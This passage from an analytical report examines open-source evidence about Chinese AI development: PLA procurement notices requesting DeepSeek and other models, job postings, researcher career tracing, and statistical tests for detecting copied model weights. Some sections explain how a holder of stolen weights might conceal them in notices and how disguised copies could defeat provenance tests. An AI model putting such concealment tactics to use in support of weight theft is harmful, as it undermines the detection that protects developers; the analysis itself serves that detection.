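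Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the DeepSeek contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips. They note that the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices every day, so these contracts are a small part of military purchasing. At that rate, the platform would post 850,000 notices in 34 days, but Datenna has collected that many military purchasing records since 2020. Datenna may have collected only a fraction of the records, or the daily figure may include something other than new notices. Until somebody explains the difference, it is safer not to calculate what share of PLA purchases involves AI.

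*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, ETO, 20 April 2026) describes what buyers requested in some of the notices. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, answer questions, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek models to help control groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda.

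By 2026 buyers were asking for several models at once. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the congressional report, describes a January request for servers that could support both Qwen and DeepSeek in a command system. In May a military buyer asked for comments on a plan to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet connection. On 2 July a buyer requested DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.

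All these developers publish weights for at least some of their models, so none of these requests implies theft. Open-weight models can also be powerful. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A PLA unit that suddenly showed such skills might simply have downloaded Zhipu's model.

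### One cyber range or two?

McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui Province sought a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". The system had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS describes a 10 July notice for a military cyber range (a closed network for practising attacks and defence) that would use DeepSeek, and quotes the same two phrases from the congressional report.

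The dates don't match, so these are different postings unless one was misdated. IANS gives no year for the July notice, but its story ran in November 2026, so the notice is probably from July 2026, 16 months after the Anhui notice. The two could still belong to the same project. A buyer whose first request failed might have reused the old text, or the later notice might extend a system that a supplier had already built. But two units might instead have copied the same template for separate projects. Probasco and colleagues noticed that requests for base security systems were strikingly similar, so shared wording is weak evidence of a shared project.

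The project number, the buyer's name and the delivery address would probably show whether the two accounts describe the same notice, but neither account gives a project number, and IANS gives no title or place for the July notice. For now, an analyst should count one confirmed case of PLA interest in DeepSeek for attack training and a possible second. Either way, the notices are requests, and the committees named no real operation that had involved DeepSeek.

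### How quickly the notices appear

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Haver found that the earliest military or defence-industry purchasing document naming DeepSeek dated from February. The interval was therefore 12 to 39 days, depending on the day in February. The buyer may instead have had in mind DeepSeek's previous model, V3, released on 26 December 2024, which would make the interval 37 to 64 days.

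Either way, the trace appeared much sooner than with ChatBIT, whose paper came out at least 11 months after Meta released the Llama model it used. Procurement requests can appear sooner than papers because a buyer can write one on the day it first hears of a model, while a researcher has to finish an experiment before publishing.

It then took somebody outside China several months, or years, to report what the buyers had published.

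| Notice | Published | Reported by | Time until the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM for a military office network | October 2024 | House Select Committee on China, November 2026 | about 25 months |
| Earliest notice naming DeepSeek | February 2025 | Haver, June 2025 | about 4 months |
| Cyber range in Anhui | March 2025 | McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026 | about 13 months |
| Servers for Qwen and DeepSeek | January 2026 | House Select Committee on China, November 2026 | about 10 months |
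| Four model families without internet access | May 2026 | House Select Committee on China, November 2026 | about 6 months |

These intervals are upper limits on how long each notice took to find, because an analyst may have downloaded it on the first day and written about it much later. A government that monitors the site daily could know about a notice within hours, as long as the site stays open. For the public, though, most of the delay came after the PLA published the notices.

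### The visits to Zhipu

According to IANS, the congressional committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. An annex to their report identifies the unit as the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, whose duties the committees understand to include cyber espionage and intercepting communications. The committees inferred from the visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit and Zhipu had some line of contact.

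American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for a judgement based on credible information that is not corroborated well enough for higher confidence. The judgement here rests on the visits, and the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The public annex on Zhipu is short, and the report also has a classified annex. The committees had received classified briefings too. If they learned of the visits from those briefings, analysts working from open sources cannot check the information.

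Even if the committees are right about every visit, the visits have several possible explanations. A PLA buyer had asked for Zhipu's GLM models in 2024, so the officers may have gone as customers. They might have gone to discuss security, recruitment or a new product. They might also have gone to hand over stolen material, but nothing in the published account points to that. A military intelligence unit interested in a leading AI company would probably visit it in any case, so the visits are weak evidence of what passed between them.

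### What sixteen chips can hold

Buyers also name the hardware they want. In May 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. The laboratory wanted to run two language models, "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The numbers in the names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, or weights.

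A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the order comes to:

16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, which is two bytes. A billion parameters then take up 2 GB, and the two models together need:

(70 + 32) × 2 GB = 204 GB

Together, the two named models would take up about 16 per cent of the memory on the sixteen chips. Cutting each parameter to 8 bits, or one byte, usually reduces quality only slightly. At that size, a model with a trillion parameters would need 1,000 GB, so it would fit on the same chips and leave 280 GB for the text it is processing. The laboratory could therefore run a model about ten times the size of the two named models combined.

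The spare memory has ordinary possible explanations, so it is not grounds for suspicion. The researchers may have wanted to adapt the larger model to their own data, and training requires storing several more numbers per parameter than running the model does. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB for 70 billion parameters, which is close to the capacity of sixteen chips. The laboratory might also have wanted to serve many users at once or to have room for next year's models.

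Toner estimated the size of a leading model at several terabytes. A four-terabyte file, for instance, would not fit in 1.28 terabytes of memory unless a thief compressed it. Compressing it from, say, 16 bits per parameter to 4 would shrink it to one terabyte, with some loss of quality. An order for two chips would not provide enough memory even for the compressed file. A notice can therefore show that a buyer lacks the memory to run a very large model on the machines ordered, but not which model the buyer will load if the memory is sufficient.

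The notices also don't show whether the buyers got their chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they could not assess how much of it the PLA uses. One request, from July 2024, was for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster whose operator could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. The supplier would keep that hardware, so an analyst counting what the PLA unit owns would miss it. Estimates of China's total computing power have the same problem on a larger scale.

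The laboratory's request for "DeepSeek-70B" may also have been a request for American weights under a Chinese name. DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Meta's Llama, which DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of R1. If the laboratory meant that model, there was no theft, because Meta had published the weights. Anyone familiar with DeepSeek's releases could also work out the origin. But the buyer did not need to mention Meta, and a supplier could relabel other weights in the same way. The congressional committees worry about the reverse case, in which an American company builds a Chinese model into a product and sells it under a new name. Their chairmen want a standard that would let buyers identify the underlying model.

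### What a buyer with stolen weights would leave out

A PLA unit with stolen weights would probably not advertise for the model, because it would already have it, and it could give the remaining work to a military institute or a trusted contractor. McFaul and colleagues note that companies that do well in public tenders can go on to win invitation-only and sole-source contracts that never appear on the open site. A new supplier's first contract might therefore be public while a later, more sensitive one is kept secret.

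If the unit did publish a notice, it would leave out the model's name and origin. It might write "a certain large model", as NUDT wrote "a certain imaging and detection system", or name a Chinese model of similar size. It would also have to change the ownership clause. NUDT's teaching request requires bidders to explain who owns the model they supply, but a unit with its own weights would tell bidders that the buyer will provide the model, and might forbid them to copy it. But PLA institutes also train and adapt their own models, and would use the same wording for those.

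Other details would be harder to leave out, because a contractor installing a model must know how much memory it takes, which chips it will run on and how many people will use it. If the model comes from an American laboratory and the machines from Huawei, somebody may have to rewrite the software that connects them, and the buyer might describe the model's structure for that purpose. A structure that matched no published model would be worth investigating. So would a minimum test score that no available open-weight model could reach, although buyers sometimes copy ambitious figures from advertisements.

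A requirement that a system work without the internet would be almost useless as evidence of stolen weights. The military office network of 2024, the four model families of 2026 and the medical system all had to run locally, and armies have good reasons to keep secret data off outside machines. The requirement would be much stronger evidence if the notice also named a closed American model, because nobody can lawfully run one on an isolated network without the developer's help. An analyst would still have to check the exact version, since OpenAI, for example, has published the weights of only some of its models.

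References to American companies need similar care. In August 2024 a research institute of China's state shipbuilding group asked for a tool to test and score a model's answers through an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. That is possible, but the phrase may refer only to OpenAI's format for sending requests to a model, which has become a common standard that DeepSeek and many other developers accept.

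Later purchases might reveal more than the original one. A unit that runs a large model needs replacement chips, maintenance and perhaps a contractor to connect the model to a new database, and a different office may write each request. If three notices listed the same delivery address and the same unexplained memory requirement, an analyst could begin to infer the size of the model, even if its name appeared in none of them. The same evidence would fit a stolen model, a secret model that the PLA had trained itself, or a large open-weight model that the unit preferred not to mention.

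## What do job postings and the movement of researchers reveal?

A military unit that already has a model still needs people to run it, even though it doesn't need to advertise for the model itself. A vague job advert would attract too many unsuitable applicants, so an employer has to name the tools engineers will use, where they will work and roughly what they will build, and rivals and foreign analysts can read those details too.

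Economists have long counted job adverts to measure demand for workers. CSET's *China's AI Workforce* did this with 6.8 million Chinese postings. A collection that large can describe a labour market, but finding out what one laboratory is doing requires reading a smaller set more closely.

### Adverts from six Chinese companies

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) is an Epoch AI study of job adverts from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), ByteDance and Alibaba. It uses a snapshot of the companies' careers sites from 23 June 2026 and was published the next day. According to Epoch AI, Wu or the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 translated each posting.

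The clearest findings concern chips. ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up inference (running a trained model) with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and TensorRT-LLM, a library for running language models on them. Wu and colleagues call this a "smoking gun" for ByteDance's continued use of Nvidia chips, and it is hard to think of another reason for the advert. But the advert doesn't show how many chips ByteDance has or which country they are in. Another ByteDance advert gave priority to applicants who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker.

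Zhipu told applicants that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips. Zhipu was promoting itself to recruits, and the model is small, with 16 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues think Zhipu's largest models have 10 to 100 times as many. Their best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models.

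Job adverts also revealed data-centre plans. MiniMax wanted people to help build its own data centres, and Moonshot wanted staff to buy data-centre capacity and combine it with rented cloud computing. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, so analysts know which region to search in satellite images. If they found the building, its power supply would be a better guide to DeepSeek's computing capacity than anything in the job description.

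American laboratories asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience, and the Chinese companies asked for 1.6. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers treated postings with no stated requirement. According to one note to the study, these counted as zero years, but according to the next, they were excluded unless they were for campus recruits. Among the Chinese postings that give a figure, the average is 3.4 years. If the two Chinese averages come from the same set of postings, about 53 per cent of that set (1 − 1.6 / 3.4) must have counted as zero. Campus recruitment made up only about 20 per cent of the Chinese engineering roles, so the researchers probably counted many other postings with no stated requirement as zero. It is fairer to compare 5.5 years with 3.4, which is still a large difference.

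Wu and colleagues found no mention of renting computing power abroad, which is one way around American export controls. They also found no figures for how much compute any of the companies has. Neither gap is surprising. An engineer in Beijing can log in to machines in Malaysia in much the same way as machines in Shanghai, so the employer has no need to mention their location.

Epoch AI cautions that a company with no job postings in an area may already have a team working on it. For instance, MiniMax had no postings for coding work, although it had released models aimed at programmers.

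The number of AI job adverts in China is growing quickly, so any single advert stands out less. Caixin Global's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) reports that the monthly average of new AI-related postings on the recruitment platform Boss Zhipin grew by 36.5 per cent in 2024 and 74.1 per cent in 2025. The 2025 average was therefore about 2.4 times that of 2023.

### Adverts as early evidence

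Unlike papers, job adverts usually describe work that has yet to be done. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (24 March 2026) described 17 openings at DeepSeek. Several of these were for work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human help. The company wanted a researcher for agent algorithms, an expert to evaluate agent data and an engineer to build the infrastructure.

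DeepSeek published the paper on its V4 model in April, too soon for anyone who answered the March adverts to have contributed much to it. Readers of those adverts could therefore see where DeepSeek was putting its effort before the new staff had produced anything, but not whether the effort would succeed. In June, Epoch AI counted 47 DeepSeek postings, including one for an engineer to build an agent "harness", the software through which a model uses tools.

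Reuters also used recruitment notices in its November review of distillation. In AsiaOne's version of the story, the records describe companies writing software to automate distillation and specialists preparing training material for smaller models. A company that distils at scale needs such workers, so an advert for them could reveal the practice even if the company never published a paper on it. But companies also hire people to prepare training data from textbooks or their own records, so an advert would be good evidence only if it mentioned another developer's model.

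### How adverts exposed hacking companies

The best example of job adverts exposing secret state work comes from computer hacking. Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that publishes the identities of suspected Chinese state hackers, linked 13 companies in Hainan province to APT40. APT40 is security firms' name for a Chinese espionage group that has broken into governments, universities and companies in several countries.

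CyberScoop's *Latest 'Intrusion Truth' data dump peels back layers on Chinese front companies* describes how Intrusion Truth's published investigation began in January 2020. The group searched for employers in Hainan that wanted people with offensive hacking skills, and found five companies whose job adverts used the same wording. SC Media's *APT40 hacking group linked to 13 alleged front companies in Hainan, China* quotes part of that wording, which described each company as a "fast growing, high-tech information security company". Some of the five had almost no other presence on the internet.

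This alone proved little because, as Intrusion Truth acknowledged, ordinary companies also hire penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One of the five, Hainan Tengyuan, asked more specifically for people who had shared ways of exploiting software flaws, could write code for Windows Trojans (malicious programs that pose as harmless ones) and could encrypt program files. Such encryption can help a malicious program get past antivirus software.

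Next, the group compared contact details. One company shared a telephone number with five others and had an office in the same building. Searches for the shared numbers and addresses turned up eight more companies, bringing the total to 13. The group traced a number in an advert from one of them, Hainan Xiandun, to a computer science professor at Hainan University who had served in the PLA. Security Affairs adds that several of the companies advertised on university websites and that Hainan Xiandun appeared to operate from the university's library.

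Intrusion Truth then compared the hiring with known attacks. In a post republished by malware.news, the group pointed out that Hainan Xiandun had advertised for Cambodian linguists in March and April 2018. That July, the security company FireEye reported that APT40 had broken into Cambodian government bodies responsible for the 29 July general election, using an internet address in Hainan. The Japan Times (2021) noted that Chinese technology companies do not usually recruit Cambodian speakers, and that the jobs paid well and involved writing research reports.

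American prosecutors later made much the same accusation. In July 2021, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* announced an indictment alleging that Hainan Xiandun was a front for the provincial office of China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors also allege that staff at a Hainan university helped with the company's payroll and gave it a mailing address. They list "Manager Chen" as an alias of the lead defendant, and Intrusion Truth had found a "Mr Chen" named as the contact in one of the adverts. No court has tested these allegations.

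The case is an imperfect example of open-source work. Zero Day's *Unmasking China's State Hackers* reports that somebody in the group's network identified the lead defendant by opening a frequent-flyer account, apparently with a leaked password. That would ordinarily be illegal in the United States, and it falls outside open-source intelligence. Zero Day also says the investigation started from an email address, whereas SC Media says the group found that address through a phone number. Intrusion Truth told Zero Day that its investigations usually begin with a tip or with an email address in a security firm's report.

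Hainan Xiandun's Cambodian adverts will look damning to somebody who already suspects the company, but an analyst without a suspect would have to notice three adverts among millions in China. Mei Danowski, a threat analyst, suspects that a government agency gives Intrusion Truth names that the agency has learned secretly, so that the group can construct a public trail to them. The group appeared to deny this. If Danowski is right, the adverts confirmed an identification that others had already made, and outsiders starting without a name would do much worse.

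Even with those advantages, Intrusion Truth did not publish its findings until about 21 months after the last of the Cambodian adverts. The indictment became public 18 months after that, by which time Hainan Xiandun had disbanded. Applicants could have known much sooner because, according to the Indian news site ThePrint, they had to translate confidential papers taken from American government agencies as a test.

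The same method helped in an earlier case. CrowdStrike's *Two Birds, One STONE PANDA* describes how Intrusion Truth found one man's contact details in recruitment postings for two companies, one of which did not appear in company records. Cyber Security News (2026) reported in August that the group had more recently used company filings, patents and military procurement documents to identify an apparent supplier of tools for hiding the origin of internet traffic.

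Some job adverts are bait, and the skills they ask for are those of the people being targeted. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025) found a consultancy advertising for a remote analyst with government experience. It concluded that both the firm and the job were fake, and probably part of a Chinese intelligence operation to recruit sources. The Record's *Five Eyes warns Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports a warning from the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries that such recruiters pay up to several thousand dollars for a report. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "entirely fabricated". If an unknown consultancy began offering large fees to engineers who maintain a frontier developer's servers, the advert might be advance evidence of an attempted theft.

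### Linking names to careers

Adverts describe the people an employer wants. To find out whom it hired, analysts turn to the names on its papers.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that gives each scholar an identifier and a list of publications. Papers usually list each author's institution, so these records also provide a rough career history. Software then arranged the institutions by year and country. Somebody who published from Peking University in 2016, Stanford in 2019 and DeepSeek in 2024 would appear to have moved from China to the United States and back.

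In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published an update by the same two researchers that added two more papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known affiliation | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
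| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Johnston and Zegart conclude that China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. More than half of the authors with a known history never did, and neither did ten of the 31 people who signed all seven papers. A Chinese company with this many capable researchers is more likely to have trained a surprisingly good model itself.

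The coverage is getting worse, however. The number of authors with no known affiliation rose from 22 (10 per cent) in the first study to 85 (24 per cent) in the update. These authors are probably the youngest, who have published least, and many of them may never have worked outside China. Author lists can also include people who have left the company, as in DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, which marks their names.

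### Confusing one researcher with another

Many Chinese researchers' names are identical when written in the Latin alphabet. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked the OpenAlex catalogue against the publications of 900 Chinese scholars. OpenAlex had split 87 of the scholars between several identifiers and had no identifier for another 72. It also merged different people. Under "zhang, zhiguo", Zhao and Chen found three unrelated sets of institutions, which probably belong to three scholars. *The myth of the academic superstar* describes the same fault in lists of the world's most cited academics, where some entries combine dozens or even hundreds of people with the same name.

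Signs of such mergers appear throughout the first DeepSeek study. Its list of American institutions where DeepSeek's authors had supposedly worked includes Pfizer, Amgen, a cancer centre, a children's hospital and a charity for infants. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although Liang studied at Zhejiang University and built an investment business in China before starting the company.

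Zegart and Johnston single out nine authors who had spent at least five years in the United States and name three. For two of those three, OpenAlex has almost certainly combined a DeepSeek employee with somebody else. Minghua Zhang is listed with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where a long-serving professor of that name studies the atmosphere. Zhenda Xie is listed with eight years "across UCLA and Optica". Optica is an optics society, and an optical physicist called Zhenda Xie worked at UCLA before moving to Nanjing University.

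These errors weaken some findings more than others. A merged profile lists more countries and more citations than either person's own profile would, so mergers would make the authors with American ties look exceptionally accomplished. Both studies report that they are, and the 80 such authors in the update average 4,108 citations. The claim that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than people thought is also in doubt. But the finding about homegrown talent probably holds, because most of these errors would add foreign experience to the record of someone who never left China.

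### Who leaves and who stays

The update reports that 70.3 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and concludes that American institutions "train researchers who leave". Its method can't establish this, because a Chinese researcher who took a doctorate at Stanford and stayed to work for Google would never sign a DeepSeek paper. The count is therefore bound to consist mostly of people who went back.

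Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with researchers who were already in the United States. An existing sample of 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, included exactly 100 who had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. This is a much better measure of how many people leave, though it covers only researchers who were already successful in 2019.

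The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two took leading roles at large technology companies and two founded their own. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. A few moves can therefore matter a great deal, and analysts who watch only the totals would miss them.

Sheehan and Zhuang also found signs that fewer Chinese researchers were going to America to begin with. Among the NeurIPS authors sampled, the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent.

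The Chinese government has tried to control some of this movement. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The following month The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Such limits would make sense whether a laboratory had stolen weights or valuable ideas of its own, so they are weak evidence of theft. They also make researchers' careers harder to follow, because fewer people attend foreign conferences or take visiting posts that would appear in their publications.

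OpenAlex is slow to record job changes because it shows a researcher's new employer only when they next publish. A move to a secret project may never appear there, although a profile on a networking site could reveal it within days.

### The skills needed to run a stolen model

A team that receives an unfamiliar file of weights has to work out how to run the model without documentation. The labels and dimensions of the blocks of numbers in the file reveal much of the model's architecture, but the team also needs the tokeniser (the table that converts text into numbers) and the exact order of the calculations. A mistake in either can turn the output into nonsense.

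Engineers then have to split a very large model between many chips, which must exchange results quickly. They may also have to adapt the software to a different make of chip and compress the weights, and they will want to process many requests at once so that expensive chips don't sit idle. To use the model for hacking or programming, they also need a harness, which is software that lets the model run commands and use other tools.

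Companies that serve their own models need nearly all these skills. ByteDance wanted an inference engineer for Nvidia chips and people who knew Chinese chips, and DeepSeek wanted someone to build a harness. Wu and colleagues report that Zhipu earned 73.7 per cent of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure, so it regularly has to fit large models to unfamiliar hardware. A hospital or bank that downloads an open-weight model might hire the same kind of engineer.

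Suppose 60 per cent of teams with stolen weights would advertise for inference engineers, and so would 50 per cent of comparable teams without them. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so seeing such an advertisement would raise a 1 per cent prior probability of theft to only about 1.2 per cent.

Hiring for inference but not for training is weak evidence of theft. A thief might hire this way because it doesn't need to train a model from scratch, but most companies that run AI models hire this way too, because they download or rent them. The one task specific to a thief is reconstructing a model without its documentation. This requires reverse engineers, whom security companies also routinely employ.

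An advert would be useful only if it were as out of place as the one for Cambodian linguists. Amazon's Trainium chips, for example, are available only through its cloud service, and Anthropic runs its Claude models partly on them. If a Chinese military contractor with no Amazon account advertised for engineers who could move a model from Trainium to Huawei chips, an analyst would want to know which model. The contractor could avoid attention by asking only for experience with "several types of accelerator", as ByteDance's advert for work on mixed chips in effect does.

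A state that wanted to run one stolen model might not need to advertise jobs, because it could borrow a few dozen engineers from existing companies or military institutes. Caixin Global puts Moonshot's whole staff at about 300 and MiniMax's at a little over 400, and only some of them can be working on inference.

### Suspicion by origin

Studying careers can cast suspicion on people because of where they were born. A recent example is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Many of its cases against academics concerned undeclared links with Chinese institutions, not theft. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the initiative's cases in December 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter had been convicted, though many others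 were abroad and beyond prosecutors' reach. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whom they had accused of hiding ties to China.

The department ended the programme the following month. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. If such treatment drives researchers to China, China gains the skills that the government wanted to protect.

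A researcher's origin is also a poor signal. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. If a laboratory employed 1,000 researchers in that proportion and one of them copied its weights, an investigation of the 380 with Chinese degrees would include at least 379 innocent people, and would miss the thief if that person had studied elsewhere. The conviction of the former Google employee Linwei Ding doesn't make origin a better signal. Thieves differ from their colleagues in their conduct, such as copying files or secretly working for a competitor, which an employer can see far more easily than somebody reading author lists.

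Those who do this research reply that it has often helped the people it studies. Sheehan and Zhuang, whose figures contradict the fear that Chinese researchers are leaving America en masse, recommend making visas more reliable and making the country a place where these researchers want to stay. According to the Hoover Institution's account of their study, Zegart and Johnston also warn that visa restrictions on Chinese students could be counterproductive. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Zero Day that naming suspected hackers puts pressure on people whom Western police can't reach. But Joe Slowik, a former US Navy officer who works in computer security, worried about naming the wrong person.

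The reply is persuasive for studies that publish totals, but the first DeepSeek study printed names. Apparently through a matching error, it listed a professor of atmospheric science as an author at DeepSeek, which many American officials regard as a threat. No harm seems to have followed, but an investigator using the same data might not have noticed the error. Researchers could prevent most such mistakes by checking each match against an email address, a field of study or a list of co-authors, and by omitting the names of people whose identity they have not confirmed.

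## Can a released model be traced to another developer's weights?

Papers, purchasing notices and job adverts describe a model second-hand, but once a rival releases the model, analysts can test it directly. A provenance test is a technical comparison that estimates whether one model derives from another. The developer may have copied another company's weights or trained its model on another company's outputs, which is called distillation. Public arguments often call both of these theft, but the two leave different evidence. A copy starts from the original's weights, whereas a distilled model has its own weights and resembles the original only in how it answers. A distilled model can therefore look independent in a test for copying.

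### Comparing two sets of weights

An analyst with both models' files can start by comparing their architectures and tokenisers. If the two tokenisers have the same 150,000 entries in the same order, they almost certainly have a common source. Comparing the weights gives much better evidence, because developers openly reuse published tokenisers and architectures, and a match in those shows only that one developer borrowed a design.

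Before training, a developer sets a new model's weights to random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of small processing units whose order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their connections would not change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect two models that started from different random numbers to have similar units in the same positions. If one model started from the other's weights, each of its units will usually still resemble the unit in the same position in the original.

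Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random numbers. In each layer, software pairs the units of one model with the most similar units of the other, then measures how far the pairing keeps the original order. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

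ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. In a layer with only five units, if each paired with the unit in the same position, every d would be zero and ρ would be 1. If units 1 to 5 paired with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences would add up to 26, and ρ would be 1 − 156/120, or −0.3.

The researchers convert each layer's correlation into a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the models are unrelated, and combine the p-values across layers. The p-values are exact under mild assumptions about how one of the models was trained, so the tester can choose the false-positive rate. With a threshold of 0.001, one unrelated pair in a thousand would look related.

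Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 published models with the same architecture. They found all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of what their software could represent. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as the original. They also compared Llama 2 with "miqu", the leaked Mistral model, and confirmed that Mistral had built it from Meta's weights.

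Somebody who deliberately disguised a copy could defeat this test, and it works only on models with the same architecture. The researchers therefore designed a second test, which compares how the units of each model respond to the same text. They used it to identify which layers of one Llama model Meta had used to build a smaller one, and it still worked after they retrained single layers from scratch. However, its false-positive rate has no mathematical guarantee. The researchers checked it on 141 unrelated pairs of models, and on two models they had trained on the same data from different random starts. For those two models, the test gave values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027 at four stages of training. The last would be a false alarm at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so a serious accusation needs a much stricter threshold.

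These tests count a distilled model as independent because its training started from its own random weights. An analyst looking for stolen weights can therefore rule out distillation as the explanation for a very small p-value.

Each test needs both sets of weights. A tester who can only send questions to the two models has to compare their answers, which is less reliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how much pairs of models differed in their next-token predictions. CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two unrelated models did.

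Ivica Nikolić and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* by using unrelated models as controls. They measured the share of prompts on which two models choose the same next token, then tested whether the suspect agreed with its supposed parent more often than the controls did. On more than 600 models, most of them made by further training published ones, the test identified 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 5 to 10 per cent of its positive results were wrong. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. Distillation also makes a model agree with its teacher, so a positive result from answers alone is weaker evidence of copied weights than a match between the weights.

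### Pangu and Qwen

The best-known public dispute over copied weights involved two Chinese models. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch.

HonestAGI compared the attention weights, which a model uses to relate words to one another, in Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen. For each layer, the group calculated how widely the weights were spread, which gave a curve from the first layer to the last. The correlation between the two models' curves was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The group also pointed to Alibaba copyright notices in Huawei's code. An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that colleagues had relabelled Qwen models, but outsiders could not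 verify the author's identity.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model. It said Pangu had an original architecture and Huawei had trained it on its own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences, which would explain the copyright notices. A GitHub reply from the Pangu side applied HonestAGI's method to Baichuan2-13B, a model from a third company, and reported correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 with Pangu and with two Qwen models.

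That reply exposed the accusation's main weakness, which is that the curves of unrelated models can also look alike, perhaps because developers use similar training methods. A correlation of 0.927 therefore isn't decisive on its own. HonestAGI needed to show how often unrelated pairs score above 0.92, and a few comparisons can't establish that. Zhu and colleagues had faced the same problem with the raw distance between two models' weights. Earlier researchers had found this distance unreliable, and it became useful only when Zhu's team compared it with the distances for shuffled versions of the same model.

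Huawei's other arguments, that Pangu has a different architecture from Qwen2.5-14B and was trained on Ascend chips, were no more conclusive. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, whereas Qwen2.5-14B uses all of its parameters. But a developer can convert an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, as HonestAGI alleged Huawei had done, and do the further training on Ascend chips.

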